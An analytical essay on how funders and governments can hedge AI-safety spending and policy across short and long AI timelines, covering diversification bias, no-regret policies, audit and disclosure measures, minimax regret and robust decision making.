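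Some programmes have increasing returns, meaning each dollar makes the next more useful. For example, a shared database of AI accidents may become more valuable to every laboratory as more of them contribute. If results grew with the square of spending, putting all the money on the likelier forecast would do 2.4 times as much expected good as an even split, and putting it all on the less likely one would do 1.6 times as much.

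High minimums are probably uncommon in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving has made grants as small as $12,000. Start-up costs also shouldn't affect a new donor's choice once someone has paid them, but they often do. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) reran experiments by Baron and Szymanska and found that people favoured charities with lower past costs even when a new donation would do just as much good at the others. A programme with an expensive launch may therefore struggle to attract donors just when their money would achieve most.

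### Preparations that undo each other

The emergency plan and the doctorates don't interfere with each other, but a public warning that names a year could harm long-timeline work. In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns that if that year passes uneventfully, people may dismiss whoever named it, and perhaps their whole community. He expects some of this in 2027. The AI Futures Project meant *AI 2027* as an illustration, but many media outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

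Suppose the example funder's short-timeline work includes such a warning, and officials stop listening to its long-timeline experts once the date has passed. If the long-timeline programme would lose less than about a quarter of its results because of this, the funder should still split its money. If it would lose more, the funder should drop short-timeline work altogether, unless it can separate the warning from the rest. It usually can, for example by keeping the emergency plan and giving the public a probability instead of a year, although a probability may do less to make a government act in time.

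Governments face harder cases, such as the American limits on chip exports, which Ord thinks may backfire by 2035. He says that when the White House drafted the limits, it considered that they might push China to build its own chip industry, but it was focused on shorter timelines.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar conflict over who should have access to powerful AI. Restricting access might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market, which they consider a serious risk if AI is a normal technology. Encouraging open-source AI would have the opposite effects. They want governments to reject nonproliferation and focus on resilience, the ability to cope with surprises.

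The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this a straw man. It says that most real proposals are for regulating large companies or for treaties between countries, and that most attempts at safety regulation have tried to protect open-source projects. It predicts that company models will become dangerous long before open-source ones do, and argues that such rules would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. That seems right as long as open models stay well behind. If they reached the same danger level soon after company models did, governments would face the conflict again.

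The conflict is mostly about laws. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call research funding an area where compromise is healthy. A foundation can usually pay for research on both kinds of risk without either project harming the other.

### 80,000 Hours and the case for focus

An organisation with plenty of money may still have too few experts to follow two strategies well. This was one reason why 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, narrowed its focus. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also covered many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its new effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well, and acknowledged that it was "taking a bet".

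It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and wanted to influence the outcome before governments and companies settled the laws and norms. It also lacked the writers and researchers to cover AI safety properly, and wanted to do that first.

Dividing attention between AI and other problems hurt some of 80,000 Hours' programmes more than others. Listing a job outside AI hardly interferes with finding AI jobs, so the job board continued to list them, though with a higher bar. But a writer can't work on AGI while writing about another problem, so 80,000 Hours said it would probably publish no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future.

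Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030, but it now says "within the next decade". According to a footnote, 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept its strategy when the forecast changed, which suggests that the strategy was always more of a bet on the importance of AI than on a date.

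One critic commenting on the original 80,000 Hours announcement argued that central organisations in effective altruism shouldn't focus entirely on a single cause while it's so uncertain which cause is best. 80,000 Hours attracts people through a general interest in doing good, and the critic cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. The critic also pointed out that shorter timelines don't by themselves make AI more dangerous.

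Chana Messinger, a new member of staff, replied that organisations should act on their beliefs when the evidence changes. She agreed that the bet could be a mistake, whether by putting off part of the audience, misjudging the size of the risk, or "eating the seed corn" of the wider movement. 80,000 Hours had also pointed to other groups that could serve people interested in other causes, including Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. If they can, the movement remains hedged even though one organisation isn't. But a smaller group may take years to build a comparable audience.

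Another commenter, untanglerfish, suggested that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. Arden Koehler, who works there, wrote that it is hard to stay open to changing one's mind while pursuing a plan with enough focus to be effective. Public conditions for changing course would help, because staff could focus on the work until one was met.

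### Splitting as a habit

People often diversify without good reason, so a funder shouldn't treat its preference for splitting its money as evidence that splitting is right.

In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) ran an experiment in which 378 students chose from six snacks to eat at three weekly classes. Among students who chose all three snacks at the first class, 25 of 56 picked three different ones, compared with only 3 of 41 among those who chose week by week. The researchers later asked students who had chosen in advance whether they would prefer a different snack. Of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety. Letting students taste every snack before choosing made no difference, so uncertainty about what they liked probably wasn't the reason they diversified.

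In another experiment, on Halloween, 13 children chose two chocolate bars at one house, and all took two different kinds. Another 25 chose one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, and only 12 ended up with different kinds. *Diversification Bias* attributes the difference to how people group their choices. *Which Is Better* (2001) found a similar pattern with music. People liked sets with little variety best, but were more likely to choose varied sets when they picked both tracks at once.

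A foundation's board may do the same when it approves a year's grants at one meeting. But the example funder has a reason to diversify that the students lacked, because a second $50 million for the same field usually achieves less than the first. A second chocolate bar, eaten a week later, is about as enjoyable as the first.

The list of options can affect how savers divide their money. Thaler and Benartzi (2001) found in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans* that some people divide their pension contributions evenly across whatever funds their plan offers. Someone who does this puts 80% into shares if the plan has four share funds and one bond fund, but 20% if it has one share fund and four bond funds. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix*, the mix of funds in a plan strongly influenced how people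 invested.

The example funder could easily make this mistake, since its staff write the list of programmes. If they propose three short-timeline programmes and one long-timeline programme, equal shares put $75 million into short-timeline work and yield 6.5 units. With one short-timeline programme and three long-timeline ones, equal shares yield 7.2 units, almost the maximum. The funder should decide how much each forecast gets before it divides the money among programmes.

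Some donors split their gifts even when they know it does less good. In *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) asked 404 Americans whether they would split a donation between a more and a less effective charity or give it all to the better one. On a scale from 1 (definitely split) to 7 (definitely concentrate), the average answer was 3.2. It rose to 4.8 among people who had read why concentrating does more good. When the researchers instead asked a similarly informed group which option was more effective, the average was 5.8. In a second study of 199 people, the average was only 4.8 after participants read that experts thought concentrating would save more lives.

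Chan and Feldman found the same habit among 1,403 Americans, who gave part of their money to the less efficient of two charities. The effect was nearly twice as large when the less efficient charity ran several projects and the more efficient charity ran only one. But they counted any gift above zero as diversification, so careless answers may have made the habit look stronger than it was.

Fairness is one motive for splitting a budget between forecasts. *The Preference for Distributed Helping* (Sharps and Schroeder, 2019) reports nine experiments with 3,016 people, who generally preferred to spread help among those who asked for it because that procedure felt fairer. They were more willing to concentrate help when one person seemed needier. A foundation's staff may feel slighted if colleagues who hold another forecast get all the money, and a director may split the budget to keep the peace,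 even though unfair treatment can't harm a forecast itself.

None of these experiments tested AI funders. Many AI safety funders come from the effective altruism movement, and the effective altruists in the study by Caviola and colleagues overwhelmingly chose to concentrate their giving, so the habit of splitting may be weaker among these funders. The experiment also dealt with small gifts, which are usually better concentrated.

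### Why equal shares are hard to beat

Equal shares can still be a good rule when estimates are poor. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal shares with 14 models for choosing investments, using seven sets of financial data. They tested each model on returns it hadn't used to set the shares. No model consistently beat equal shares on risk-adjusted returns or on the amount of trading required. The models' errors in estimating future returns outweighed the gains from their calculations. For a portfolio of 25 US stocks, the basic model would have needed about 250 years of monthly data to do better than equal shares.

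The example funder can also do worse by calculating the best split than by splitting its money evenly. Suppose the evidence supports 40% credence in the three-year forecast, but the funder is equally likely to estimate 10% or 70%. Calculating the best split from its estimate yields 6.2 units on average, while an even split yields 7.1. If its estimate is only ten percentage points too high or too low, the two methods yield almost the same amount.

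Errors of thirty points are quite possible for AI timelines, since forecasters disagree by more than that and have no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from. But DeMiguel and colleagues compared equal shares with calculated ones, so their result favours a simple hedge over a precise one and doesn't support betting everything on one option. It is also weak evidence about cases where one option is far better than the rest. In earlier research by Caviola and others, experts thought the best global poverty charities were about 100 times as effective as the average one. With a gap that large, even a rough estimate will probably identify the better charity, and an even split between the two would waste almost half the money.

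### When to stop hedging

The table shows what the example funder's best hedge achieves as the funder becomes surer of one forecast, assuming square-root returns and equal stakes. Betting everything on that forecast yields 10 units if it is right and none if it is wrong.

| Credence in favoured forecast | Best hedge | Units if forecast is right | Units if forecast is wrong | Expected gain over betting everything |
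|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $31 million | 8.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | $6 million | 9.7 | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| 90% | $1.2 million | 9.9 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 95% | $0.3 million | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

At 60% confidence, a funder that hedges gives up 1.7 units in the future it expects and gains 5.5 in the other. At 90%, it still gives up very little, but hedging isn't worth it if a second programme adds more than $1.2 million in overheads. That amount wouldn't cover many salaries, so it is reasonable to stop hedging at 90%. However, if success in the less likely future mattered three times as much, the best hedge at 90% would be $10 million.

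Narayanan and Kapoor have stopped hedging against a sudden advance in AI. They reject such scenarios, so they see no need to plan for a world beyond the one in which AI is a normal technology. They compare our position to that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but not for electricity or computers.

The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor's attitude to early complacency about COVID-19. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a camp of "base-raters", who doubted the worst forecasts because the world rarely changes quickly. One example proves little, since other scares have come to nothing. But the project also argues more generally that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability for faster progress, so a funder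 can't tell from their essay whether to hold back $6 million or almost nothing.

Other forecasters give numbers, and none of those who expect early arrival puts the chance close to 90%. In the spring, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts by 2028. In late November, when Patel asked about an intelligence explosion before 2029, Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. If the example funder gave the three-year forecast a 27% chance of being right, it would put about 88% of its money into long-timeline work. Even at 55%, it would put about 40% there. At Erdil's 20%, the funder could justify spending about $6 million on short-timeline work, as long as running the second programme cost less than that.

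## Which AI policies pay off under every forecast?

A government that can't tell which forecast is right can look for policies that are worth having under all of them. People often call these *no-regret* policies. The benefits of such a policy must exceed its costs under every forecast, so a large gain under one can't make up for a loss under another.

### Why few policies pass the test

The costs include *opportunity cost*, which is what the same money, staff or political attention would have achieved elsewhere. Suppose the example funder is considering a $10 million institute to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and would take the money from its two programmes in proportion to their 31–69 split. Those programmes would then achieve about 0.28 units less if transformative AI arrives in three years, and about 0.43 units less if it arrives in fifteen.

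If the institute adds 1 unit in the three-year future and 0.3 in the fifteen-year one, it does some good in both, but it still fails the test because the funder would have done better in the fifteen-year future to leave the money where it was. The funder should probably pay for the institute anyway, since the expected net gain is about 0.2 units and the most the funder can lose is 0.13. *Low-regret* is the accurate term for policies like this and for most that people call no-regret.

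The test gets harder to pass as one considers more futures. Funding the institute might not pay off if AI progress stalls, or if the danger comes from something the institute doesn't test for. The amount also matters, because the first $10 million for testing could pay off in every future even if the tenth $10 million would not. A policy can also be worth its cost to a country as a whole even if some people there deeply regret it.

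Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a typical list in March 2025. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, named four "no regret" actions that would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

- building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI
- getting governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy
- investing in chip factories and electricity generation
- making the leading AI developers more secure.

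Expanding the electricity supply may not pay off if AI arrives in 2029. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a new American power plant typically waits four to six years for approval to connect to the grid, and state reviews can extend transmission line construction to ten years or more. A plant that applied today could easily come online too late if AI arrives in three years. Chip factories are doubtful for a different reason, since anyone who thinks more computing power brings the danger closer might regret building them under every forecast.

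### What two rival camps agreed on

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a workshop on AI forecasts. Sayash Kapoor came from the "normal technology" side and Thomas Larsen from the team that wrote *AI 2027*, while the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini belonged to neither group. Over two days, the participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought in Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland and drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the six published in Asterisk that November.

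They agreed on several policies that they consider sensible in any future:

- Fund research on *alignment*, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend, and build other controls in case it fails.
- Don't give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
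- Strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and give independent safety researchers legal protection.
- Build enough expertise in government to follow what the industry is doing.

They also agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, and that very rapid progress inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

Their reasons differ, most clearly on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think it helps but expect other controls to provide much of the protection. The *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, leaving alignment as the main protection. Both sides would therefore support funding alignment, but they would probably disagree about how much. On critical systems, the *AI 2027* team thinks it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI that has been rigorously shown to be safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect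 people to remain responsible for controlling AI. On secret progress, the *AI 2027* team fears an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data to slow progress, but they want the information made public regardless.

Events and revised forecasts have since made some of the essay's predictions outdated. All six thought that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Those dates were two to four years later than their medians when *AI 2027* came out, so the two camps wrote the essay when they were unusually likely to agree. The team has since shortened its forecasts so much that its November 2026 update is hard to reconcile with "probably not before 2029".

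The six also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction failed in September 2026, when AI solved a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their prediction that AI could soon reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks has held up better. It's too early to judge their prediction that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

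The other camp has moved less. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework is correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. The camps probably disagree more about dates now than when they wrote the essay. This makes the essay weaker evidence of a shared forecast, but no less useful as a list of policies both camps support, because neither made its support conditional on when strong AGI arrives.

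### What over-preparing costs

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on a timeline. Their robust policies would be worthwhile whether transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track trends, and forums for international coordination. For laboratories, they list safety research, and for research funders, better forecasting and measurement. These are mostly skills and institutions, which can stay useful even if the way AI works changes.

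Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AI will arrive soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it won't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timelines openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

A common argument for preparing early is that being underprepared is worse than being overprepared. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare early and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they will only have trained experts and built testing laboratories sooner than they needed to.

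The opposing argument is that unnecessary precautions do more harm than they seem to. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source development, and prevent people from using AI defensively. They can also discourage research, and no one can count the discoveries lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument from asymmetry, taken far enough, could justify almost any precaution.

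These hidden costs can change whether a policy is worth adopting. As an invented example, suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion to comply with and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the three-year forecast is right, but none otherwise. The rule is worth having at any credence in that forecast above 5%, so at the example funder's 40% it looks well worth having. If the hidden costs bring the total to $10 billion, the credence must exceed 50%, and the funder should oppose the rule. It isn't a no-regret policy in either case, because if the fifteen-year forecast is right, the money is spent without preventing any damage.

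Sarma and colleagues look for actions that are valuable in every scenario. This narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because governments must still decide how much to spend on those actions and what to do about threats they don't cover. On security, however, they think governments should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing laboratory too early is a much smaller mistake than missing a dangerous capability.

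### Two more lists

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, including two members of Congress and experts from government, industry and research institutions. The participants disagreed about timelines but broadly agreed that no-regret preparation was valuable. They especially recommended contingency plans and war games, which prepare officials for an AI emergency without anyone having to predict that one is close.

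After the forum, the federation drew up six options for the American government:

- Define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and list the signs that it is approaching.
- Build the capacity to test AI systems independently.
- Run war games and write contingency plans.
- Set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents.
- Create a coordination hub, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center.
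- Work more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain.

War games come closest to passing the strict test, because they are cheap and take little time. A permanent hub is a larger commitment, and if AI develops slowly, it might mostly duplicate the work of existing agencies. The agreement at the forum is also weaker evidence than the joint essay. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, co-hosted and helped fund the event, and the federation notes that the participants didn't necessarily endorse the options.

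For economic policy, Anthropic collected nine ideas from outside researchers in October 2025 and sorted them by how badly AI might disrupt work.

| Scenario | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all scenarios, including modest effects on jobs | Grants for on-the-job training; tax changes that favour retraining; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centres and power |
| Moderate: falling wages and job losses for much of the workforce | Support for workers displaced by AI; taxes on AI use or computing power |
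| Fast: dramatic job losses and growing inequality | Public investment funds that own stakes in AI; value-added taxes; new taxes on business wealth |

Even the policies in the first row don't all pay off in every future. Under the training proposal, the government would pay employers perhaps $10,000 a year to take on and train workers. If AI can do the work those people are training for by 2029, much of the money will have been wasted. Faster permits would directly benefit Anthropic, which needs data centres, though that doesn't make them a bad idea.

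The second row has a good candidate for a low-regret policy. Two researchers proposed a programme for displaced workers that could start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with the number of people who lose their jobs. If few do, the government can keep it small. Waiting until the losses appear could be much worse because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, retraining and benefit systems take years of legislative and administrative work to set up. Even an early start may not be enough. Anthropic conceded in its June 2026 economic framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI might make some of the proposals inadequate before governments could carry them out.

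### What governments and companies have adopted

Disclosure has made the most progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* alongside the framework. It names three state transparency laws that the company supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns about such risks, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

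The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most advanced models and, with some exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

In the United States, audits depend on a promise by AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but that the government announced no way to enforce them.

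The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any outside audit was complete. The joint essay proposed a much firmer requirement, with evaluations both during training and at the end of it.

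Voluntary government testing of AI models has also grown. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A month later, the president signed an order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't check what a review involves.

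Governments have adopted parts of most of the lists, usually in a weaker form. None of these measures bans companies or agencies from putting AI in charge of critical systems, though both camps in the joint essay wanted such a ban.

### Are no-regret policies too weak?

In the same newsletter, Clark worried that powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and wrote that his four no-regret actions would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if it did.

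He gave three examples of stronger actions that a government or company might regret if AI took longer to develop. Extreme security at AI laboratories would make spying harder, but it would slow the work and make staff miserable, and they might later abandon security altogether. Compulsory testing by outsiders before release would add delay and could provoke a backlash, as California's proposed safety law, SB 1047, did in 2024. Dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might get politicians to act, but they could give criminals ideas, and politicians might ignore later warnings if nothing happened.

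The objection is to the test itself, which rules out any policy that does harm in even one future. Suppose a government has the political support to pass only one of two measures. A no-regret measure does 1 unit of good in either future, and a stronger one does 5 units of good if AI arrives in three years and 1 unit of harm if it arrives in fifteen. At 40% credence in the three-year forecast, the stronger measure has an expected value of 1.4 units, so the government should choose it. At 27%, its expected value falls to about 0.6 units, and the no-regret measure is better. The two measures have equal expected value when credence in the three-year forecast is one in three. A government that considers only no-regret policies will choose the weaker measure no matter how likely the three-year forecast becomes.

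One reply is that no-regret measures build the capacity that stronger ones need. A law requiring outside testing achieves little without qualified testers, and voluntary agreements give testers experience before such a law exists. According to *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of RAND's research on advanced AI is that people must develop the tools they would need in a crisis long before it comes. Disclosure by companies could also help by showing legislators which risks to target. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 no one knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

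Amodei now thinks it is time for stronger action. He writes that measures such as disclosure laws "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Only fifteen months earlier, Clark had listed compulsory testing among the actions one might regret. Being wrong about it would probably be less regrettable now, because Anthropic's Mythos model showed that at least the cyber risk is real. A stronger policy can therefore become low-regret as evidence arrives.

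The reply is much less convincing if AI arrives very soon. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and advise starting immediately on whatever can be done quickly. Governments may then have to rely on powers they already have. In June 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The administration took this step without waiting for a testing law, and it was far stronger than anything on the no-regret lists.

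Weak measures might also replace strong ones. Duball calls the White House accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and it could prove to be one. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would require outside audits of leading developers and add incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to EY (2026). But legislators who believe the companies are already auditing themselves may feel less need to pass it.

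### Who pays the hidden costs

Other critics think these policies are already too strong. An audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion, but 20% at one that brings in $10 million. An open research project may have no revenue. The largest companies could therefore regard an audit rule as no-regret, or even welcome it, while it drove some of their competitors out of business.

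Clark himself made a related objection in *GPT2, Five Years On* (2024), where he complained that people used "safety" to justify oversight without measuring the risks or working out how the harm would happen. He thought the power such rules create could be dangerous in itself, and worried that people who are almost certain AI will destroy humanity may feel entitled to do anything to stop it. An agency that can block models could use that power against a company the government dislikes. To prevent this, Amodei proposes limiting the power to the four risks and adding protection against political favouritism, but that protection would have to work under governments no one can foresee.

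Legislators can spare small firms most of the direct cost by exempting them. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the White House accord covers only six very large companies. These limits reduce the money wasted if either measure proves unnecessary. But both measures would miss a dangerous model from a small company or an open project, which becomes more likely as the cost of building a given level of capability falls. A government could instead apply the rules to any model with certain dangerous abilities, whoever made it. Small developers would then have to pay for a test to show that the rules didn't apply to them, unless the government tested their models for free.

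## Can decision methods without agreed probabilities help?

A funder whose board can't agree on probabilities can still ask how badly each plan might turn out. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage published minimax regret, a rule for choosing on that basis, and British electricity planners have since used it to decide how much generating capacity to secure. A newer method, robust decision making, simulates each plan in thousands of possible futures to find out where it fails.

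### Minimax regret for the example funder

*Regret* is the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. *Minimax regret* means choosing the plan whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. If the example funder knew the date, it would spend all $100 million on the right kind of work and achieve 10 units. Its regret in each future is therefore 10 minus what its plan achieves there.

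| Short-timeline spending | Regret if AI arrives in three years | Regret if AI arrives in fifteen years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| $31 million | 4.4 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| $50 million | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| $71 million | 1.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| $100 million | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The even split has the smallest maximum, so the rule selects it. The calculation doesn't use the funder's credences, so the answer would be the same if the funder gave the three-year forecast 4% instead of 40%. At 40%, the funder loses very little by following the rule, because an even split does almost as well as the best split.

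The stakes do affect the answer. If success in the three-year future is worth three times as much, regret there triples too. With *x* million dollars going to short-timeline work, the two regrets are equal when:

3(10 − √x) = 10 − √(100 − x)

This gives about $71 million for short-timeline work and $29 million for long-timeline work. Maximising expected value at 40% credence would give 80–20.

A simpler rule would be to choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer regret. Suppose an early arrival does 20 units of harm that no grant can prevent. Every plan's worst outcome then occurs in the three-year future, so the simpler rule puts all $100 million into short-timeline work and ignores the other future. Minimax regret still recommends an even split, because the 20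 units are the same under every plan and cancel out of the regrets.

### Splitting even when returns don't diminish

When returns are linear, a funder maximising expected value puts the whole budget behind one forecast, but a funder using minimax regret still splits it. Suppose each million of a $100 million budget does one unit of good if spent on the correct forecast and none otherwise. With *x* million dollars in short-timeline work, regret is 100 − *x* units in the three-year future and *x* units in the fifteen-year one. An even split has a largest regret of 50, and any other division has a larger one. If success in the three-year future is worth three times as much, minimax regret puts $75 million into short-timeline work and $25 million into long-timeline work.

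The economist Charles Manski has used this kind of reasoning to argue for diversification in public policy. His standard case is a planner who must assign each patient to one of two treatments without knowing which works better. Under minimax regret, the planner gives each treatment to some of the patients, even though a treatment benefits the hundredth patient as much as the first.

At 40% credence in the three-year forecast, the example funder can expect 10 fewer units from the split than the 60 it could expect from long-timeline work alone. A funder that trusts its 40% and accepts Karnofsky's argument that foundations shouldn't be risk-averse has no reason to give up those 10 units. Minimax regret is more attractive if the board has no probability it trusts.

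### The list of futures can decide the answer

In 2015, Britain's National Grid used minimax regret across 19 scenarios to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts, and that the other 17 could have changed a good deal without affecting it. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, at most two scenarios determine the answer when a planner is choosing a single quantity. By 2021, a government-appointed panel of experts was worried about how extreme National Grid's two deciding scenarios were.

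The example funder could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a board member adds a third future, in which AI arrives in three years and success is worth three times as much as in the other two. The recommended split changes from 50–50 to 71–29, even if everyone on the board thinks the new future has a one-in-a-thousand chance. So the board still has to argue about which futures to include, even though it has avoided an argument about their probabilities.

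### An option nobody chooses can change the choice

Suppose an organisation offers to build an emergency institute for $100 million, all or nothing. The institute would achieve 14 units if AI arrives in three years and none if it arrives in fifteen. A funder using minimax regret would turn the offer down, because accepting it would mean a regret of 10 in the fifteen-year future. But the offer raises the best possible result in the three-year future from 10 units to 14, which increases the regret of every other plan there. The funder would therefore put $77 million into short-timeline work instead of $50 million, whereas a funder maximising expected value would not change its allocation after rejecting the offer.

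Anderson and Zachary show that if a planner is choosing from a fixed list, any option that is clearly the best in one scenario can become the minimax regret choice once someone adds a suitable decoy. Applicants could exploit this by submitting proposals they don't expect anyone to accept. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes decoys less effective.

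Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply by citing the economist Jörg Stoye, who showed in 2011 that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of eight axioms. One of them is that a new option can't change the choice if, in every future, some existing option does at least as well. A decoy can therefore change the choice only if it would beat every other option in some future, and in that case the funder learns something from it about how much good was possible.

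Savage himself later made the best-known case for using probabilities. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a different set of reasonable-looking axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with their own probabilities. Anderson and Zachary conclude that any rule without probabilities will break some axiom that people might want a rational decision to satisfy.

### What to do with partial knowledge

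Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which is a serious fault when the funder has good ones. If strong evidence put the chance of early arrival at 5%, an even split would have an expected value of 7.1 units, a quarter less than the 9.5 from the best split. A funder maximising expected value would choose an even split only if its credence in early arrival were 50%, so using minimax regret amounts to acting on a credence the funder may not hold.

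Planners who don't agree on exact probabilities can still agree on limits, for example that each extreme scenario is less likely than the ordinary one it resembles. Anderson and Zachary describe a method in which the planner then minimises the largest expected regret that any probabilities within those limits could produce.

If the example funder's board agrees that the chance of early arrival is between 10% and 40%, this version of minimax regret gives the 31–69 split that maximises expected value if the chance is 40%. If the range instead runs from 20%, Erdil's figure, to 55%, which allows for Kokotajlo's "above 50%", it gives an even split. This is probably the most useful form for AI timelines, because it uses what forecasters agree on without weighting the forecasters.

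### How robust decision making works

Minimax regret needs a short list of futures and a figure for how well each plan does in each one. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on those either. Analysts use it to look for strategies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives in many futures, and by the standards of people with different values. Lempert (2019) says in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the method uses computers to improve decisions, not predictions.

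The analysts and the people affected by the decision work through five steps, and usually repeat them several times.

1. They list the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they could take, the measures of success, and the ways these might be related.
2. They propose a few strategies and run each one through a large number of simulated futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each strategy fails.
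4. They compare the trade-offs between strategies, such as cost against reliability.
5. They revise the strategies to deal with the failures, add new futures and test again.

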